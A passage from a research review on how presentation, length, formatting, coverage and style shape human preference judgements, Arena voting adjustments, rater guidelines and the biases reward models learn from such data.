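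### Effects on readers' decisions

How an answer is presented can affect both whether readers like it and whether they reach the right conclusion. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "rhetorical misalignment" to mean presentation that leads people to worse decisions than they could have made from the same information.

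In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience gave 939 responses to questions from the US medical licensing examination. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases.

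The wording of the analyses may not have caused these harmful changes, because the analyses also differed in their facts, conclusions and choice of points. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% gave it up after reading an analysis that reached the wrong answer, compared with 5.6% after reading one that reached the right answer. Even a correct analysis can therefore mislead, though its wording may not be the reason.

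One participant first answered correctly because the patient reported hearing well, but switched answers after reading in the analysis that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give potential losses extra weight. It also illustrates the effect of coverage, since an equally accurate analysis could have left that possibility out.

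Only a simulation held the facts constant, by requiring each model to present the same pool of claims. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played two readers, one rational and one with common human biases. They disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 wrote the analysis and on 16.0% when a small open model did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can affect decisions.

The rational reader's accuracy complicates that conclusion, because it ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model had written the analysis. A fully rational reader with the same facts should do equally well every time. Either some models lost or garbled facts as they wrote, or the wording influenced the supposedly rational reader too.

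When the models could choose their own facts, the disagreement rose from 1.1% to 9.9% for GPT-5.1 and fell slightly, to 14.1%, for the small model. The choice of content may therefore matter more than the wording for a strong model, but the readers were simulated, so this is weak evidence about people.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested different rhetorical patterns on real readers. Their 98 participants judged whether each of 40 claims was true and could ask for advice before settling on an answer. The advice followed one of eight patterns, including these four:

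- The direct pattern stated the key fact.
- Scaffold explanation reasoned towards the conclusion step by step.
- Socratic questioning asked about something missing from the evidence.
- Alternative framing surrounded the relevant facts with related but distracting context.

Across all the patterns, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Scaffold explanation, which added about 22 percentage points, and the direct pattern were among the most effective. Socratic questioning did not significantly improve accuracy and took significantly more time than the direct pattern. Participants became more confident under every pattern, including those that did not make them significantly more accurate.

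Participants ranked alternative framing significantly above every other pattern, although its gain of about ten points was not statistically significant. They ranked the direct pattern only in the middle. They had learned after each claim whether their answer was right, so they had some chance to notice which advice worked.

In this study, people's preferences among rhetorical patterns overlapped enough to produce a clear favourite, even though overall agreement on the ranking was modest (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model trained on such preferences could therefore learn something about rhetorical strategy, but it might learn the strategy that people enjoy most instead of the one that helps them most.

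Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Each pattern appeared with only five claims, which never changed, so a pattern could look effective because its claims were easy to check. Some patterns also changed the facts by removing a crucial detail or adding absurd statements. The experiment therefore compares patterns that differ in both content and presentation.

### Instructions to raters

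Crowdworkers in experiments often apply their own standards, but raters who produce training data usually follow written instructions. NVIDIA has published the instructions for two of its datasets.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked raters to prioritize, in order, following the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity. Completeness counts as part of correctness. Raters should prefer the answer with better formatting even when the prompt does not ask for a particular format. A preference for formatting in the data is therefore not always a bias, since a model that learns from such labels to add tables and headings may be learning what the developers asked raters to reward.

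*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger, later dataset that treats length more carefully. It contains about 40,000 preference pairs from more than 6,400 raters. Before choosing between two answers, raters scored each one for correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. They were supposed to base their choice first on helpfulness, then on correctness and completeness, and then on coherence and clarity.

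In most cases, length should not directly affect an answer's score. Raters should lower the coherence score if irrelevant details make the answer long, and the completeness score if it is too short to include important information. They should favour the shorter of two answers only if the two tie on everything else, and then only slightly. Raters should also mark an answer down for technical language that an average adult would struggle with, if a simpler version was possible, or for basic language when the person asked for a specialist treatment.

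Raters are therefore supposed to judge what a difference in length means for coverage before they choose. If they succeed, their choices will reflect coverage even when length also varies. Wu and Aji's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since length affected even separate ratings of accuracy.

Under the same instructions, raters should generally prefer an answer that addresses a question's ambiguity, but they should not fault an answer for ignoring it if the answer follows a natural interpretation and is easy to understand. For the butter question, the first rule favors the survey of readings, which addresses the ambiguity. The second rule may excuse the verdict for ignoring it, because the verdict follows the interpretation that most people would probably have in mind. What a reward model learns about such questions will depend on how raters reconcile the two rules.

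### The reasons raters give

In 2023, Fangyuan Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers and experts to justify their ratings of long answers, which offers some evidence of how raters apply these standards. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* used the factors from that study as a starting point for its ten types of error, but dropped those that seemed too subjective, including ease of understanding. Its regression on overall scores therefore left out a factor closely related to structure.

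Wang and colleagues required a written justification for every choice in HelpSteer2-Preference. They selected 6,618 representative justifications and used a language model to classify what each one discussed. The table shows some of the results.

| What the justification discussed | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| How informative the answers were | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
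| How well written they were | 38.0% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 36.7% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| Truthfulness | 16.0% |
| How well structured they were | 13.5% |
| Authoritativeness or assertiveness | 0.3% |

This is evidence against the claim that raters ignore coverage, because how informative and relevant an answer is depends largely on which points it includes. The researchers counted completeness together with correctness, but only 16.0% of justifications discussed truthfulness, so completeness may account for much of the 61.4%.

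Raters mentioned organisation less often, discussing how well structured the answers were in about one justification in seven. The classification did not distinguish the order of ideas from headings and lists. In a further 9.8% of justifications, raters discussed whether the answers were logically sound, which is related to structure but also concerns the quality of the reasoning.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues counted keywords instead. They linked 49.4% of justifications to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and about a third to verbosity. Each of these categories can combine different qualities. In the keyword lists from the earlier dataset, "wrong" and "missing" both count towards correctness, and "clarity", "structure" and "bulleted" all count towards coherence. "Comprehensive" and "thorough" count towards verbosity, so some raters who seemed to be discussing length were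 probably discussing coverage.

One example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines compares two answers that differ mainly in what they cover. Both describe the benefits of renewable energy in plain prose, one in 50 words and the other in 43. According to the sample justification, they approach the question from slightly different angles, and the first is arguably better because it adds information about the transition to renewables. Raters who learned from this example were explicitly allowed to choose an answer for the points it covers.

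The percentages also call for caution because raters who have read that completeness matters may cite it even if something else influenced them. Only 5.9% of the justifications mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance, but raters may instead have learned from it which reasons to write down.

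People also can't report influences they haven't noticed. Hardly any justifications mentioned assertiveness, yet *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. The two results don't contradict each other, because the raters and instructions differed, but an unnoticed influence would produce this combination. Discussing the 2023 study of long answers, Hosking and his co-authors similarly doubt that introspection can fully reveal raters' biases.

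Asking for reasons can change the judgement. In their first experiment, overall scores were more closely related to errors when the same person had just checked for those errors. Hindsight could also have affected the explanations in the study by Cheng and colleagues, because the medical participants saw the correct answers before explaining why they had changed their own.

Even so, most raters discussed how informative the answers were, which would be odd if this had no bearing on their choices. Their justifications make it likely that coverage affects preferences, but don't show by how much. The evidence for structure is weaker because fewer raters mention it and the counts include mentions of formatting.

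### Disagreement and unsettled preferences

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Wu and Aji measured an agreement of only 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained raters of HelpSteer2-Preference did better, scoring 0.489 on a version of the scale that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

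Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed best, and dropped about 10% of pairs because even those three were far apart. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rating showed no clear winner. This raised agreement to 0.878.

This cleaning removes careless ratings and pairs of answers that are about equally good, but it may also remove useful information about strategy. For instance, raters may disagree about the butter answers because some imagine the person in the kitchen asking and others imagine the advice writer. If developers discard the pair because of that disagreement, the reward model loses an example of a question whose best strategy depends on who is asking.

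Raters' training may also affect how certain they seem. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's raters tended to call an answer clearly better, while another's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, though the prompts also differed.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a rater may not have a settled preference. It draws on decades of survey research. When political scientists asked the same people the same questions months apart, the earlier and later answers to some questions were almost unrelated. Some respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Others formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

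To look for the same behaviour in AI training data, the researchers found cases in which one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Giving a verdict or staying neutral is a choice of rhetorical strategy, and this person's view of that choice apparently changed between ratings.

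In 44 cases, a rater gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. These counts come from a small set of inconsistent cases, so they do not imply that most ratings in the dataset are meaningless.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

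Both datasets, however, contain scores rather than choices between two answers. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another may still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. There is also some evidence that choices capture differences that scores miss. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

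Consistent ratings also don't settle what a preference means, because raters can each be consistent while applying different standards. One may understand "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as practical. For a reward model, these differences would be another form of hidden context.

If unsettled preferences only add random choices, so that a share q of choices are coin flips, a feature's effect on the win rate is multiplied by 1 − q. The number of comparisons needed to detect the effect is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − q)². A researcher needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons if a fifth of choices are random, and four times as many if half are. Strategy would therefore take more comparisons to learn, which is the weak conclusion, but learning it would still be possible.

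Systematic effects are a more serious problem, because collecting more choices does not remove them. If raters without a settled view tend to go by whatever is easiest to notice, such as length or a confident tone, a reward model trained on more data will only learn those cues more precisely. Judgments of coverage may be especially vulnerable to this, because raters often have to guess what the asker needed. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, they compared answers to prompts from other people's conversations with chatbots.

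## Statistical studies of large collections of votes

In an experiment with a few hundred raters, researchers can change one feature of an answer at a time, but they cover few kinds of question and miss small effects. Public voting sites gather more than a hundred thousand choices on whatever people ask, which covers more kinds of question and can reveal smaller effects. But nobody controls how the two answers in each comparison differ, so researchers have to use statistics afterwards to separate the effects of different features.

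### How Arena adjusts for style

The best-known of these sites is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. It gives each language model one score instead of scoring each answer, so the chance that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B), where β is a model's overall strength.

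In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extend the formula to

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, lists or bold type), and each γ is that feature's weight, which is the same for every model. For length, the researchers divide the difference by the combined length of the two answers. As a result, z is only 0.02 when an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is compared with one of 500, but 0.33 when an answer of 40 tokens is compared with one of 20.

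Fitting the formula produces the models' scores and the style weights together. Length had by far the largest weight of the four style features. The scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched in all four features. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

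In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression. They told another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the chatbot's replies into five tones and to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. They also ran the regression without length and formatting.

| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with only emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|
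| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold type | 0.014 | – |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

If these weights apply to features scaled to a standard deviation of one, the usual way to make weights comparable, a lead of one standard deviation in length gives an answer a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong model. The same lead in headings gives it a 50.7% chance. A researcher would need about 560 votes to detect the first effect and about 37,000 to detect the second, so most experiments with paid raters would have too few votes to detect the smaller weights.

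The last column shows that a feature's weight depends on which other features are in the regression. Leaving out length and formatting makes the weight of a very positive tone almost 50% larger, because enthusiastic answers also tend to differ in length and formatting.

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama case is unusual because Meta had optimised the model for votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have disclosed that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the dispute and said it would also rank the public version of the model. Optimising for votes evidently produced a model whose rank depended partly on style and tone. It is unclear from the drop whether the model's coverage also improved,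 since any such improvement would count towards its own score.

Arena still adjusts for style in this way. The company, which was called LMArena for a time, has published the code, which accepts any measurable feature of a comparison. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records some later changes. In August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of models that search the web to the unadjusted formula by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and it added two features to correct for those voters' bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with.

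### Hidden causes behind the weights

Arena's regression treats everything it doesn't measure as substance. A model's score combines its accuracy, its choice of points and their order, so the ranking can't show which of the three affected the votes.

The weight for length has a similar problem. Since every model has its own score, this weight depends mainly on whether a model does better on prompts where its answers are unusually long for that match-up. Those answers may be longer because they contain more useful material. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with quality, since step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

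Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives reason for caution about such weights. It describes a rival voting site, a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, while adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often omitted formatting, from ninth to fifth. But the regression also associated longer loading times with winning. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the weight may reflect something the regression left out, which could also be true of the weight for length.

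Stronger models may also write longer answers. In a blog analysis of about 98,000 Arena votes, Liu (2026) predicted winners from 11 features of style and tone. He measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.656 overall, but only 0.585 when the two models had similar win rates. The weight of word count was also 76% smaller between such models than overall. A good part of the raw association between length and winning therefore seems to exist because stronger models write longer answers.

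Averages also hide differences between prompts. In Chen and colleagues' data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the second result to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. A single weight for each tone cannot represent how the preferred tone changes with the prompt.

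### Factors of content

Headings and words are easy to count, but studying coverage requires a person or a program to read the answers. Researchers began using language models for this in 2023.

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared. They used GPT-4 and text matching to record each summary's length, fluency, invented and off-topic facts, and how much of the source it reused. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with these factors as the competitors. When raters preferred one summary to another, each of its factors counted as beating each of the other's, excluding factors the two shared.

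In 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the factor most strongly linked to winning was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice. High coverage of the source ranked fifth, ahead of having no invented facts. Minimal coverage and several off-topic facts were among the lowest-ranked factors. The winning summaries tended to include much of the source without straying from its main subject. Long summaries and broad coverage did better with news articles than with Reddit posts.

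However, this method can't separate the effects of overlapping factors. If a short summary loses because it omits something important, the loss counts against both shortness and low coverage, and the researchers found that the two often occurred together. They also measured coverage by how much of the source a summary included, regardless of its importance. Their ranking is best understood as a list of traits that were common among winning or losing summaries.

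In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers in about 5,200 Chatbot Arena conversations on 29 properties. They then fitted a separate regression for each type of request. Each regression included all 29 properties, so it estimated the effect of each one with the others held equal.

When users asked for advice, rich information and length were both among the three properties they favoured most. Information therefore predicted votes in addition to length, but the regression recorded only which answer was longer, not by how much, so length may still explain some of the apparent effect of information. When the user's intent was unclear, the three most favoured properties were relevance, helping to clarify the intent, and freedom from severe errors. This is direct evidence that votes reflect rhetorical strategy, and that a regression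 can detect some of this from a few hundred conversations if someone first labels the answers and sorts the questions.

### Letting a program find the differences

Those two studies could find only what the researchers had thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start by looking for the ways in which paired answers differ. Their method has four steps:

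1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical description of how the two answers differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these descriptions from 32 features, using an average of about four for each pair. Having to make do with so few encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable difference.
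3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail this check.
4. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts raters' choices when the difference in word count stays the same.

The first three steps don't use the votes. They identify the dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the differences raters had a chance to judge. The fourth step finds the expressed preferences, the differences that predict what raters chose.

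Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM. On average, the features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. The features therefore captured roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, using about four nameable differences per pair. In one dataset, 60% of raters' written explanations for their choices matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

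What raters can express depends heavily on how developers produce the answers. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models by ordinary random sampling, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question or refused. For Community Alignment, developers prompted a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers were fairly consistent in style but differed in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues or offered practical steps.

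This qualifies Rosset and colleagues' worry about pairs from one model. Developers can get varied content from a single model if they ask for it, and may not get it from 21 models if they leave the variation to chance. The argument's second premise is that features vary together in the pairs raters compare, and this seems to be more a fault in common practice than a property of preference pairs.

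The table lists some expressed preferences. Each figure compares an answer's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival with its rate when it has less, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Difference in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of abstract advice on mindset | +17 |
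| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances instead of making a definite recommendation | +1 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

Several of these are choices of rhetorical strategy, so they give a rough idea of how much strategy affects preferences. A difference of 8 points is a split of about 54% to 46%, which takes around 1,200 relevant comparisons to detect. The feature for definitive answers was present in 12% of the Reddit pairs, so a researcher would need about 10,000 pairs, which is a lot for an experiment but modest for a preference dataset. On these figures, existing collections are easily large enough to measure the average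 effect of a broad strategy, provided other features don't vary too closely with it.

The effects depend on context. Reddit users favoured definitive answers, while PRISM's raters, who often discussed abortion or religion, favoured neutral ones. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on circumstances hardly changed the win rate. Raters may not have cared about this choice, or opposite preferences on different questions may have cancelled out. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets, as developers commonly do, can cancel out conflicting preferences.

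The result for sustainability is unlikely to reflect hostility to the subject, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. The raters apparently made a sensible judgement about coverage, but a reward model could learn from it to penalise sustainability even where it matters.

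A reward model can learn at least one crude strategy from votes, namely whether to refuse. Arena's users often chose unsafe answers over refusals, and a reward model trained on their votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other parts of the test. But refusing is an extreme case of leaving things out, and stock phrases make it easy to recognise, whereas choosing between two relevant points about butter is much subtler.

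The study's method limits what it can show about coverage and structure. The autoencoder never receives the prompt, so it can detect that an answer mentions sustainability but not whether the question called for it. Adding the prompt in the form the researchers tried didn't improve predictions. The autoencoder also works from one list of numbers for a whole answer, which probably preserves little about the order of its ideas. Finally, the features correlate with people's choices but haven't been shown to cause them. Movva and colleagues correctly point out that a model can learn a feature either way, but a model that learns a mere correlate learns to favor something that didn't make the answer good.

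### Accuracy and its visible signs

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might dominate voters' choices on those prompts and the embeddings probably don't capture it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how factuality compares with the other features.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* kept such questions. Averaged over types of request, an answer whose only advantage was having fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time. The figure was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones. GPT-4-Turbo identified the errors, and the researchers agreed with 85% of those it found. Labelling mistakes would tend to pull all three figures towards 50%, so voters may be somewhat more sensitive to errors than these results indicate. Severe errors clearly affected votes, but there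 is little sign that smaller ones did.

People who can't check a claim may rely on signs that somebody else has checked it. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 24,000 comparisons between models that search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They also generally preferred community-driven sites as sources. A reward model trained on these votes would probably learn to reward the presence of citations much more than whether they support the claims.

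As the argument would lead us to expect, voters give a visible feature credit that a less visible one deserves. But here citations stand in for factuality. The study doesn't establish that the same thing happens with the choice and order of points, which readers can partly judge without checking other sources.

### Whether length is a bias or a measure of content

Adjusting for length makes sense if length is a distraction. The main objection is that people who prefer longer answers may be choosing them for the extra content, a possibility that Wu and Aji's experiment left open.

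*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark from 2023, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise their scores just by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

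To test the correction, the researchers told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its uncorrected win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

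The better match suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than people do. It doesn't show that length doesn't matter to people, because Arena did not yet adjust for style and its ranking therefore included any preference its voters had for length.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, a step on the causal path from the choice of model to the judge's verdict. That description fits padding, but it fits less well when the instruction asks for as much detail as possible. A model can follow such an instruction by adding useful points, and the correction for length then discounts those points along with the padding.

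The researchers had to guard against one version of this mistake. A developer could cut short the answers that a model was bad at, so that its failures were always short. Because the regression can't separate the effect of shortness from the poor quality of answers that happen to be short, it would attribute the failures to length and adjust the model's result upward. To prevent this, the researchers limited the weight for length so that poor performance would first lower the model's own score.

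The same confusion can erase the credit for good coverage. In the earlier worked example, a relevant point is worth 1.0 and 100 words are worth 0.2, so an answer with one more point and 100 more words wins 77% of the time. If model A typically has that lead over model B, an ideal adjustment for length would remove only the 0.2 and leave A with a win rate of 73%.

A regression that measures length but not coverage can't make that adjustment. If each extra point comes with exactly 100 words, the regression attributes the whole effect to length, so A's adjusted win rate is 50% and the ranking no longer reflects its better coverage. If 100 extra words bring only half a point on average, length receives a weight of roughly 0.7 and A's adjusted win rate is about 62%. Making no adjustment has the opposite fault, because a model could then gain 0.2 by adding 100 words of padding.

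Movva and colleagues held word count constant, so the figures in the table of expressed preferences leave out any part of a feature's appeal that the regression attributed to length. A feature such as "covers more of the relevant options" would be especially likely to look weaker than it is.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *DecipherPref*, tried to separate length from content directly in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

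The researchers had GPT-4 judge altered answers against its own normal ones. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no new information, lost more often than they won. Normal answers lost to detailed ones but beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length influences the judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. This supports the objection, but the judge was an AI, and people who skim may be more easily swayed by length.

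The division between information mass and desirability doesn't isolate coverage. Entropy rises with any new content, whether or not the person wanted it. When the researchers asked for lengthy answers with broad, unrelated details, those answers lost badly even though their information mass was similar to that of the normal ones. The number of points an answer makes therefore counts toward information mass, while the relevance of those points counts toward desirability, along with correctness and politeness. Teaching a model what to cover would require using both parts and separating relevance from the rest of desirability.

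Hu and colleagues also propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which is simple and avoids having to correct for length afterward. The choice of points can still affect the result, since a 50-word verdict on butter can be compared with a 50-word survey. However, this method can't show whether a third point would have been worth another 20 words.

### Style as something people value

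Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, disputes another assumption behind the adjustments, that a liking for style should be removed. He argues that people keep buying new books that retell familiar history because the telling has value of its own. He attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a personality that was more fun and more succinct than that of other models at the time. If training on preferences makes a model more enjoyable to use, users benefit.

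He gives two reasons why RLHF lengthens answers. Many users prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, and longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. The first reason is largely a preference about coverage, but the second is an impression that may be false, and a vote for the longer answer could reflect either.

Lambert complains that many developers took what he calls chattiness too far, producing models that did well with AI judges but showed no comparable improvement on Arena. He gives Starling Beta as a better example. This 2024 model's answers became longer with training, and it rose ten places on Arena. He thinks the extra text was good enough to help the people voting, though the rise alone can't prove that.

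Some evidence suggests that formatting is partly a matter of taste. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did much worse than answers with bullet points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Raters disagreed about this more than about any other feature. Neither group seems mistaken, and a developer could reasonably let users choose.

Whether a leaderboard should count style therefore depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a model for its customers may want the unadjusted votes, while a researcher comparing models' knowledge may want them adjusted for style. For teaching a model rhetorical strategy, it matters much less whether the preference is legitimate. Even if people do like a few extra words, a reward model that attributes the value of relevant points to length will still encourage padding.

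## Tests of reward models and AI judges on matched answers

Researchers can avoid the uncontrolled differences between answers on voting sites by building matched pairs. They change one feature of an answer, give both versions to a reward model and see which scores higher. If people also compare the two versions, the researchers can check whether the model gives the higher score to the one people prefer.

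It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model that adds technical terms may also tidy the grammar or drop a point, and those changes may affect the score. One remedy is to rewrite the answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. Researchers then compare the two rewritten versions, because both contain side effects of rewriting.

### Five features, one at a time

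Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to test five features, with 100 questions for each:

- Length: the altered answer is wordier.
- Structure: a list replaces prose.
- Jargon: technical terms replace plain ones.
- Sycophancy: the answer flatters the user or agrees with the user's opinion.
- Vagueness: many broad claims replace a few specific ones.

They use "structure" to mean list formatting, which is a matter of style, so their results don't concern the order of ideas. Of the features they test, vagueness comes closest to rhetorical strategy. In their example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer covers more but is more loosely organized, listing weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them.

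The researchers tested three AI judges and four reward models, all four trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, disagreement was lowest on lists, at about 15%, because people also preferred lists. On jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance.

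Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to look for the source of these preferences. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The raters' choices therefore explain the preference for lists fairly well, but they favour jargon only slightly. The researchers conclude that reward models can exaggerate small imbalances in the data.

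Some of this exaggeration may come from how it was measured. If people choose the version with jargon 54.4% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that version a lead of about 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would score the jargon version higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. It would then disagree with people on more than 40% of pairs, even though its probabilities were correct. The lead would still matter in training, because a chat model can raise its score by adding jargon even if the gain is small.

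A second result fits the argument's third premise better. People favored jargon less often in the matched pairs than in the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that other features varied along with jargon in the training data, whereas the matched pairs isolated it and made it easier to notice. For example, if knowledgeable answers tend to contain more technical terms, a reward model could learn to reward the terms when people actually preferred the knowledge. But different people judged the two sets, which could also explain some of the difference.

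The researchers then tried to correct the models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This breaks the link between having the feature and being preferred. After retraining, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 3.8 points for sycophancy and 4.7 for lists. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

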